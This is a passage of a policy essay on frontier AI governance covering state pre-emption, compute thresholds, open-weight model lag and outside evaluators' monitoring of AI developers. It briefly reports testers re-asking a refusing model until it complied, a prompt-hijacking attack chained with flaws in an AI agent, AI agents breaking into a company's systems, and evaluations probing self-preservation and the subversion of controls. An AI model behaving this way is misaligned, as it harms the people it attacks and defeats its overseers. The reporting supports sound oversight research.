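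The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI governance is the new normal* describes 2025 as the year when the debate turned from international coherence to the reality of fragmentation. The table supports that description as far as the number of bodies goes. Cihon, Maas and Kemp proposed three questions for finding out whether the bodies adjust to one another: whether their rules and principles contradict each other, whether they take steps to complement one another, and whether they organise themselves to fill gaps before anyone forces them to.

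Cihon and colleagues suggested answering these questions with surveys of experts and officials, maps of which bodies cite which, and software that compares their texts. Such measurements could show whether coordination was rising or falling from year to year, whereas individual examples can show only that it happens.

### Different rules and contradictory rules

Two rules can differ without contradicting each other. California gives a frontier developer 15 days to report most serious safety incidents, and New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, gives it 72 hours. A developer that reports to both states within 72 hours obeys both laws, though filling in two forms and tracking two definitions of an incident costs money.

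Outright contradictions are harder to find. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example from Matt Schruers, head of the Computer and Communications Industry Association, a trade group. Some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages, while others restrict the collection or storage of the personal information they would need to do so. This is a real conflict, but it concerns websites and apps more than the training of frontier models. Schruers also fears that states will define AI products differently, so that a company can't tell which of its products a law covers.

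According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), CCIA's chief economist estimated that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue he expects from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends almost entirely on how much he thinks state laws slow adoption. He also counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025, of which states enacted 131. That count is a poor guide to the burden on frontier developers because it covers AI bills of every kind.

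### Shared definitions and joint tests

The wording of laws provides better evidence of coordination. The EU AI Act defines an AI system in nearly the same words as the OECD, which had revised its definition in 2023 while the EU was still negotiating the Act. New York's governor had the state's frontier AI law rewritten to follow California's more closely. California allows its emergency services office to accept a federal incident-reporting standard in place of the state's own if the federal standard is at least as strict.

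California's provision is an example of what the Bennett School at Cambridge (2026) calls functional equivalence. Under this principle, governments judge a partner's rules by whether they give equivalent protection, rather than by whether they resemble their own. This lets countries cooperate without agreeing on a method, and so keeps the variety that Carlisle and Gruby's first condition requires. But someone still has to judge what is equivalent, and a government that wants to attract developers has a reason to be lenient. Where the outcome depends on the least careful developer, a single lenient judgement may matter more than many strict ones.

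Shared definitions can also leave the same gap in several laws. California's law covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and New York's law and the leading bill in Congress use the same threshold. This is convenient for companies, but none of the three would cover a dangerous model trained with half that amount of computing. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 operations, so its rules would cover that model if the developer offered it in Europe. In this case, two centres with different thresholds give more protection than they would with harmonised rules.

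The national AI institutes coordinate on method. Their network launched in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. In their first joint exercise, several institutes ran similar tests on Meta's open-weight model Llama 3.1 405B to see how much small differences in procedure changed the results. A later round tested AI agents in several languages. This work meets the condition about learning from one another quite well. If the institutes in London and Singapore get different scores for the same model, they need to know whether the model or the test is responsible before either can rely on the other's result.

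Joint testing has not yet led to joint decisions. The institutes needed no permission to run Llama because anyone can download it, but the developer of a closed model can decide who sees it and when. The members have also not agreed on what a government should do if a model fails. If an institute found a serious flaw and shared it with nine partners, the developer could still release the model in all ten jurisdictions unless a law in one of them prevented it.

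### How much freedom US states have

The dispute over state AI laws in the United States tests autonomy, the first attribute in Carlisle and Gruby's model, because federal law can pre-empt, or override, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes a December 2025 executive order in which President Trump told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

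In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement, which is not a statute. The commission argued that a state law like Colorado's AI Act gives way to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no power to override state law.

Carlisle draws on earlier work by Graham Marshall to argue that real autonomy matters more than formal autonomy, because a central government can leave local bodies their powers and still steer them with money or burdensome requirements. Colorado kept its formal powers after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over its 2024 AI Act, but in May 2026, before any court had ruled, the state replaced the act with a weaker law based mainly on giving notice. The lawsuits may have pushed Colorado to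 retreat, but the act also had critics inside the state, so the timing doesn't prove that they did. That same month, though, Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law that the CCIA had asked him to veto.

Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have changed quickly. In June, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reported on a bipartisan House draft. In July, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act. It would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. These are the main subjects of the state frontier laws. States could still regulate the people who deploy and use AI, protect children, and set terms for their own purchases.

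Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections. Trahan then published a summary of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws and leave more protective ones in force, which she calls "floor preemption". Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Broadband Breakfast noted at the end of November that she had not released the full text.

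An invented federal deadline of seven days for reporting incidents shows how much depends on the type of pre-emption.

| | California | New York | A state with no law |
|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | 15 days | 3 days | No duty |
| A federal rule replaces state rules | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
| A federal rule sets a floor | 7 days | 3 days | 7 days |

Replacing the state rules would improve protection in two of the columns but weaken it in New York. A floor would also improve it in two, without weakening it anywhere. It would be closer to Carlisle and Gruby's recommendation, too, because it combines a general rule with room to experiment. However, states could experiment only by making their rules stricter, and someone would have to decide which of two laws is "more protective" when one has a shorter deadline and the other a wider definition of an incident.

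The industry reasonably objects to a floor because a developer has one training process and usually releases one model nationwide, so it may follow the strictest state's law everywhere. New York's legislature would then in effect set the rule for Texans, who don't elect it. A state rule on frontier models is therefore less local than a town's rule limiting its beach to residents, which few people elsewhere notice.

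In December 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah who opposes broad pre-emption, accepted part of this point. He told the panel on which Schruers spoke that states are "laboratories of democracy". He wanted them to keep control over fraud, deepfakes and children's safety online, and Washington to deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that the National Governors Association had proposed a similar division the previous month. This division follows the same principle as the Pasadena smog example, that the authority should be as large as the problem.

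By that logic, catastrophic risk from frontier models belongs to Congress or to an international body. But Congress had still not passed a frontier law by early December, so the state laws were the main binding American rules on the subject. If Congress removed them before it had something at least as strong to replace them, authority would formally sit at the right level, but the risk would be less governed. Fiefia objected to a three-year ban because "three years is a lifetime in AI."

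### Gaps that bodies fill without a disaster

State laws are the best evidence that some governing bodies fill gaps left by others. California and New York passed laws because Congress did not act. According to Lau and colleagues, Trahan's revision would go further and require disclosure and audits when developers let AI systems do most of the work of creating their successors. The revision is still a proposal, but if enacted, it would set a rule before the worst harm it addresses has occurred.

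The largest international gap is between the United States and China, the two countries with the strongest AI industries. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it was due to meet by November. Beijing welcomed the talks, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

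Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Scott Bessent, before leaving for Shenzhen in November, described the American aims as avoiding misunderstandings with China, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and setting up a direct channel for the two sides to warn each other of serious incidents. Afterwards, he said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included this. In Crawford and Ostrom's terms, the agreement is at most a norm, and outsiders know of it only through one side's account.

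The two governments take account of each other, and the incident channel is the most promising part of their dialogue because both gain from a warning. The dialogue does not yet limit what either country's developers may build. At the same summit of Pacific economies, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. He has accepted bilateral talks but rejected the kind of general rule that Carlisle and Gruby's fourth condition calls for.

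Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) doubts that governments will close such gaps in advance, and argues that a lasting system may emerge only in response to a crisis, when doing nothing has clearly become worse than cooperating. Its case studies of earlier crises suggest that governments respond best when they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring. If so, an incident channel or a joint test that is already in place would help governments respond to a crisis, a benefit that is not visible in quiet years.

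### A network like the internet's

In September 2026, more than 30 countries, most of them European, called for stronger measures to control frontier AI. President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway led the call. *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer* (Komaitis, 2026) summarises their demands as mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation, common standards and incident reporting. The signatories also want to explore a new international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold.

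Komaitis considers the testing and reporting essential but has doubts about the institution. He argues that the internet became global without one body in charge. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes technical standards, regional registries hand out the numbers that identify devices, and the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers coordinates names such as web domains. Each has a narrow job, and people created new bodies as new problems appeared.

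Komaitis's best example is internet security. In 1988 a self-copying program, the Morris worm, disrupted large parts of the internet, and the response was disorganised. An emergency team followed, but it never became a world authority. Other networks, industries and countries set up their own teams, and from 1990 a forum called FIRST helped them share information. He wants AI institutes to grow in the same way. An evaluator in Nairobi might notice a problem with a local language that one in Silicon Valley would miss, and common methods would let others check the finding.

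The comparison is weakest where rules have to restrain someone. A network that rejects the common internet standards loses its connection to everybody else, so it has a selfish reason to adopt them and nobody needs to fine it. A frontier developer, by contrast, may gain by skipping a safety test, as in the example of the five developers. Leicht similarly complains in *The Early Death of International AI Governance* that many AI safety advocates misunderstand international governance by modelling it as a coordination problem.

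Internet institutions persuaded networks worldwide to adopt common protocols, but they have had much less success with a rule that asks each network to bear a cost for outsiders. In 2000 the Internet Engineering Task Force published a recommended practice for blocking outgoing traffic with forged return addresses, which attackers use to flood other people's networks. A network that installs the filter pays for it, while most of the benefit goes to others. More than two decades later, many networks still do not filter.

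Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet, and he takes this as a reason to build up independent expertise. Without it, he rightly argues, governments depend on the companies they regulate for evidence. A network is well suited to the work he describes. Evaluators benefit from comparable results much as network operators benefit from compatible protocols, and incident teams gain by warning one another. He also asks for accreditation and controlled access to models. But a company can refuse access, so his network needs governments to require it, and a developer may move if only some of them do.

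The institution in the Finnish–Norwegian call is meant to supply that missing authority, and it could use the network's tests as evidence. Its reach would depend on who joined. A mostly European coalition can set conditions for selling a model in its own markets, which gives it some influence over any developer that wants European customers, but much less over what a developer trains and uses inside its own data centres in California or Hangzhou.

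## Boundaries: who is a frontier developer, and who can be kept out

Ostrom's first design principle is clear boundaries, because people who limit their use of a shared resource need to know that outsiders won't take what they leave. When a family at Törbel kept a cow off the summer pasture, it left some grass uneaten and gave up the cheese it could have made from that cow's milk. If strangers could have brought their own herds up the mountain, those herds would have eaten the grass, and the family would have given up the cheese for nothing.

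The same applies to the outside world's capacity to absorb risk from AI. Suppose security teams can cope with four risky releases a year, and five developers each plan one. If one developer waits until the next year, the teams can keep up. But if a sixth company then releases a risky model, the teams still face five. The developer that waited has lost a year's sales without making anyone safer, and it is unlikely to wait again.

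Ostrom's boundary principle covers both the users and the resource. In the cases that Cox and colleagues reviewed, clear boundaries around the users were more strongly associated with success than clear boundaries around the resource. For frontier AI, the users are the companies that can train the most capable models. The resource boundary is harder to define, because somebody has to decide which models are risky enough to include.

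### A small group with an expensive entrance

Few companies can train a frontier model, mainly because of the cost. A chip like Nvidia's H100 performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training, so a run of 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. A cluster of 30,000 chips would finish it in just over three months. The $140 million excludes experiments, failed runs, data and staff.

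According to *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, only a handful of today's models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. The briefing cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The number of developers may rise more slowly, since one company can train several such models.

The chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use for training, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced ones. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines that the most advanced chip factories rely on. A government with power over one of these companies can limit who becomes a frontier developer. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022, when it restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China.

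At Törbel, the villagers decided whom to admit. Frontier developers have no such right, and competition law would probably forbid them from agreeing to keep a newcomer out. Governments do most of the excluding, often for reasons, such as military rivalry, that have little to do with protecting a shared resource.

Export controls are also imperfect. Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing slower chips it could still sell in China. The United States banned one of these, the H800, a year later, but the Chinese developer DeepSeek already had some and trained its V3 model on about 2,000 of them. Smugglers have carried restricted chips into China, and Chinese companies can rent chips in data centres abroad. The United States has also reversed its own controls. In 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of the H20, another chip made for the Chinese market, then allowed them again within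 months.

Still, the controls have probably slowed Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money.

### How long the lead lasts

An outsider doesn't need a frontier cluster if it can download a model that is nearly as good. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The estimate is based on an index of general ability that combines scores on many benchmarks.

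For each day, Epoch took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the overall leader was not significantly better. This test is lenient because any statistical uncertainty counts in the open model's favour. If the open model must score higher than the model it is catching up with, the average lag grows to six months.

The true lag may be even longer. Epoch notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones. It also notes that the leading companies do not always release their strongest models. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. However, researchers often run private tests on open models through outside hosting companies, which may lower the scores.

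*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers only cyber skills. It reports that leading open-weight models trail the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, one of which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests and cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks cyber skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

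Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that, as of October, GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on the institute's index of cyber ability. It matched the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier.

| Estimate | What it measures | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Scores on many general benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | 70 short cyber tasks | 4 to 5 months |
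| AISI, July 2026 | Simulated attacks on whole networks | Almost 7 months for the best open model |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of cyber ability | 6 to 7 months |

These four rows come from different tests, so they are not reliable evidence of a trend. A lag measured in months can also hide a large gap in ability if the leaders have just improved sharply. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models. AISI and CAISI later jointly tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model. The Decoder reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive tasks.

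A model can be well behind the leaders and still be dangerous. In a test that Epoch published in October, GLM-5.3 used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. This is easier than finding an unknown flaw, because the fix shows an attacker where to look. But anyone can run GLM-5.3 on their own machines, and no developer can cut them off. When another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, occasionally refused AISI's cyber tasks, the testers asked again until it complied.

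The lag also limits how long the leaders can usefully hold back. OpenAI's two-week halt to certain training in the summer of 2026 was much shorter than the four-month lag. If all the closed developers paused for a year, open-weight developers might catch up, though perhaps more slowly than the past lag suggests, because some of them learn from the leaders' models.

### Where the laws draw the line

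Lawmakers have to choose a boundary for frontier AI, because it has no physical edge as a pasture does. Most have based it on the amount of computing used to train a model. This is a rough guide to danger, but a company can estimate it before training starts, when there is no model to test.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the 10^26 in California's SB 53 (DLA Piper, 2025). New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, both use California's threshold (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*). California's law also counts the computing a developer uses to modify a model after the original training run (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

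All three states add a second threshold, based on revenue. Every developer that trains a frontier model must report serious safety incidents, but only those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year must also write, publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A start-up that raised billions of dollars from investors but sold nothing would therefore fall below this threshold, however powerful its model.

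New York's original law would have covered that start-up. According to an article on JD Supra, the law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computing to train frontier models. It also covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a larger model's answers) if training them used more than $5 million of computing. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that legislators replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended definitions in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* do not mention distillation.

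Törbel's boundary kept outsiders off the summer pasture, but a developer below the legal threshold may still train and release what it likes, with fewer duties than its larger rivals. New York comes closest to controlling entry. From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law) requires the responsible office to publish a list of those who have filed. The list will resemble a membership roll, but a company joins by filing a form and paying a share of the office's costs, and the other members have no say.

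Epoch's estimates of training compute show which models would exceed each threshold. The last two columns apply the thresholds whether or not each law was in force when the company released the model.

| Model and release date | Weights | Estimated training operations | Epoch's capability score | Above 10^25 (EU)? | Above 10^26 (three states)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 | Yes | No |
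| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | Open | 3.3 × 10^24 | 133 | No | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | Closed | 5 × 10^26 | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | Open | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 | No | No |

Grok 4, GPT-5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.5 have similar scores, but by Epoch's estimates only Grok 4 crosses the states' threshold of 10^26, and Kimi K2.5 is below even the EU's. Epoch labels its figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative, so they don't establish that GPT-5 is below the states' threshold. Kimi K2.5 is more clearly below it, because Epoch rates that estimate as likely and the model would have needed almost 20 times as much computing to reach 10^26.

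The EU partly remedies this, because the European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are comparable to those of models above it. The White House's voluntary review examines certain closed models for cyber risk but reportedly does not cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

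### How efficiency moves a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. If the amount needed falls threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations would need about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. Soon afterwards, a developer could reproduce it without crossing even the EU's threshold. Renting the chips for the final training run would cost about $15 million after two years instead of $140 million, even at the same hourly price.

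How soon this happens depends heavily on the rate.

| Yearly fall in the computing needed | After one year | After two years | Time to reach 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| Fivefold | 2 × 10^25 | 4 × 10^24 | 1.4 years |

All these rates are plausible. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. Their range was five to 14 months, or roughly a fivefold to less than twofold reduction each year. They measured how well models predict text, so the rate for a specific skill such as breaking into networks could be quite different.

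Comparing pairs of models gives a rough check, though a single pair can be very misleading. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than the original GPT-4 21 months later with about a sixth of the computing, which also works out to a nearly threefold reduction a year. The same calculation for Kimi K2.5 and Grok 4 would give an absurdly high rate, since Kimi K2.5 apparently used about 1/86 as much computing and came out only half a year later. Some of that difference may reflect how xAI chose to train Grok 4, or an error in Epoch's estimate.

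Running a model is also getting cheaper. Epoch found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year. No threshold for training compute would restrict someone who downloads such a model.

California's legislature found that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that more legislation may then be needed. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend changes. But the law requires the department to ensure that "frontier model" still refers to models at the frontier. If the leading developers use ever more computing, that could mean recommending a higher threshold, which would exempt models with older capabilities that were still dangerous.

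### Who gains from keeping others out

One drawback of boundaries is that they can protect the developers already inside from competition. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most capable models. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, argued later that year that some large companies were stirring up fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open-source models. A developer that helps design a licence can make it expensive for newcomers, whether or not the licence improves safety.

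Outsiders may also do useful work. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls this overstated, because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

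Supporters of the state laws can reply that the laws' thresholds spare small firms. California's legislature wrote that it wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and only companies with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety plan, which they can easily afford to write. This reply is a convincing defence of the state laws, but it doesn't answer the objection to export controls, which deny chips to small Chinese firms as well as large ones, or to a licence that every new developer would need.

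The reply also exposes a conflict between fair competition and Ostrom's principle. Exempting newcomers helps competition, but an exempt newcomer may be the outsider who takes what careful developers leave. Lawmakers could reduce the conflict by basing duties on what a model can do and paying for small developers' safety tests. Basing duties on capability would require testing models after training, so developers could not be sure in advance which rules they would face.

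For now, the leaders are fairly easy to identify, because the newest capabilities come from a few companies with very large clusters. More efficient training helps those companies too, by letting them do more with their chips. The leaders will find it much harder to keep a particular dangerous capability to themselves once one of them has shown that it is possible. The computing needed to reproduce it falls, and eventually somebody may publish the weights. An agreement among the leaders can therefore shape how a capability is first released, but on recent evidence it may control access for only about half a year. Its value depends largely on how many flaws defenders can repair in that time with the leaders' best models.

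## Monitoring: who checks the developers, and what they can see

If the leading developers agreed to hold back a dangerous capability while defenders repaired flaws, each would want to know whether the others were keeping the agreement. In many of the communities Elinor Ostrom studied, people could monitor one another with little extra effort while doing their ordinary work.

### The farmer at the gate

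In Murcia and Orihuela, in south-eastern Spain, each farmer could take water from the canal for a fixed time before the next farmer's turn began. A farmer near the end of his turn would like to run over, and the next farmer, waiting close by, would like to start early. Ostrom pointed out that each man's presence deters the other. Monitoring takes no extra effort, because both are already there to water their fields, and the waiting farmer gains by watching because he gets his full turn.

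This works because the water is in plain view. A farmer can see an open gate from the path, but he could not police a neighbour who pumped the same water from a hidden well. The farmers also need a measure that they all accept. With timed turns, they can check a clock to see whether someone has run over. In Valencia a farmer could ordinarily take as much water as he needed provided he wasted none, and it is harder to agree on whether water was wasted than on whether a turn ran over.

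The monitors must also answer to the people who share the resource. Among the cases Cox and colleagues reviewed, this accountability separated successes from failures much better than the mere presence of monitors did.

Accountability is more complicated in AI because much of the damage from a careless developer falls on people outside the industry. In Orihuela, the farmers who used the canal were also the ones who went short when it ran dry, so a guard who answered to them answered to the people at risk. If the five developers in the earlier example all profit from skipping safety tests, they would be content with a monitor who saw nothing. A monitor of frontier AI therefore has to answer partly to outsiders.

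### Rivals who test each other

OpenAI and Anthropic came closest to monitoring each other in the early summer of 2025. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that each company ran its in-house tests on the other's public models. Both published their results on 27 August.

Anthropic's tests looked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), attempts at self-preservation, willingness to help with misuse, and the ability to undermine safety tests. The testers used simulated situations and switched off some of the models' usual external safeguards. They found that OpenAI's reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, behaved about as well as Anthropic's own models or better. Two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing to help with misuse. Nearly all the models from both companies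 were sycophantic to some degree. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own reasoning models answered more and made more mistakes.

Each company learned something about a competitor and got an outside assessment of its own models. But the exercise covered only models already on the market, and OpenAI had launched the newer GPT-5 before the results came out. The two companies also used different tests, so they had no common measure. A company may have spent months correcting its models against its own tests, which would make those models look better in any comparison.

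The exercise also could not show whether a rival had skipped a safety test before release. Similarly, a farmer who inspects his neighbour's field a month later can't tell from the crops how long the gate was open.

Developers also exchange warnings through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic founded in 2023. OpenAI described it that year as a venue for safety research and responsible practices. Members have since agreed to share information about weaknesses in models, threats and worrying capabilities. This is valuable because a trick that defeats one company's safeguards may well defeat another's. But each member decides what to report, so the forum cannot catch a member that withholds information.

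### Testers from outside

Government institutes can see things that a company would not show a competitor. OpenAI has voluntary agreements with CAISI in the United States and AISI in the United Kingdom. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf. CAISI at first thought that attackers could not use the flaws because other protections blocked them. It then combined them with a hijacking attack on the AI agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. Early access had helped the team understand how the system was built, so an outsider without it might have wrongly concluded that the flaws could not be used.

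METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has become the most active private monitor. It accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Featured Research*, but companies give it free access to their models. Its income comes from other sources, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. It can therefore displease a developer without losing income, but the developer can still refuse access next time.

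METR's freedom to publish has varied from job to job. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. A month earlier, METR (2026) had published a review of a report in which Anthropic argued that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research and development. METR originally concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. It later updated the review and published both versions.

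METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot that comes closer to Ostrom's mechanism. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw chains of thought. One monitor could therefore examine four competitors in the same month. If such checks became regular, a careful developer could learn whether its rivals were careful too, without any of them showing their models to one another.

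### Evaluators inside the building

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to letting outside evaluators work inside it with about the same access as employees. Sam Altman soon promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies and evaluators then had to settle who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had said evaluators should publish their main findings "without editorial control". Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks as saying both companies were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports.

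Ten days later, Anthropic announced terms for METR that were close to Amodei's pledge. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams. Employees may speak to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

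OpenAI announced its first four embedded assessors on 16 November, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms are narrower.

| Evaluator | Host | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Redactions in preset categories |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run in the first phase |
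| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months; restricted contact with staff |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

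Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but notes that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. That check would be the most useful one for a pact among developers.

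OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that its team is allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Readers can then tell whether the team found no problems only because its access was restricted.

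Monitoring also depends on employees being willing to talk to outside evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, the dismissals may make other employees more reluctant to answer evaluators' questions.

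The companies have a real reason to restrict access, because an evaluator could take trade secrets to a competitor or have them stolen. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models, although it believed they had reached no sensitive information. Reuters describes one proposal to bar evaluators from working inside two companies at once, which would protect secrets but make the companies harder to compare.

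Anthropic likens its scheme to bank supervision, in which examiners work permanently inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a regulator, and a bank cannot choose or remove them, whereas Anthropic chose its evaluators. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for its work, although the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard that METR meets more easily than Accenture does.

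### Audits required by law

From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo an outside audit every year. California's contribution is a registry that can show who offers audits, but auditors also need a standard to audit against.

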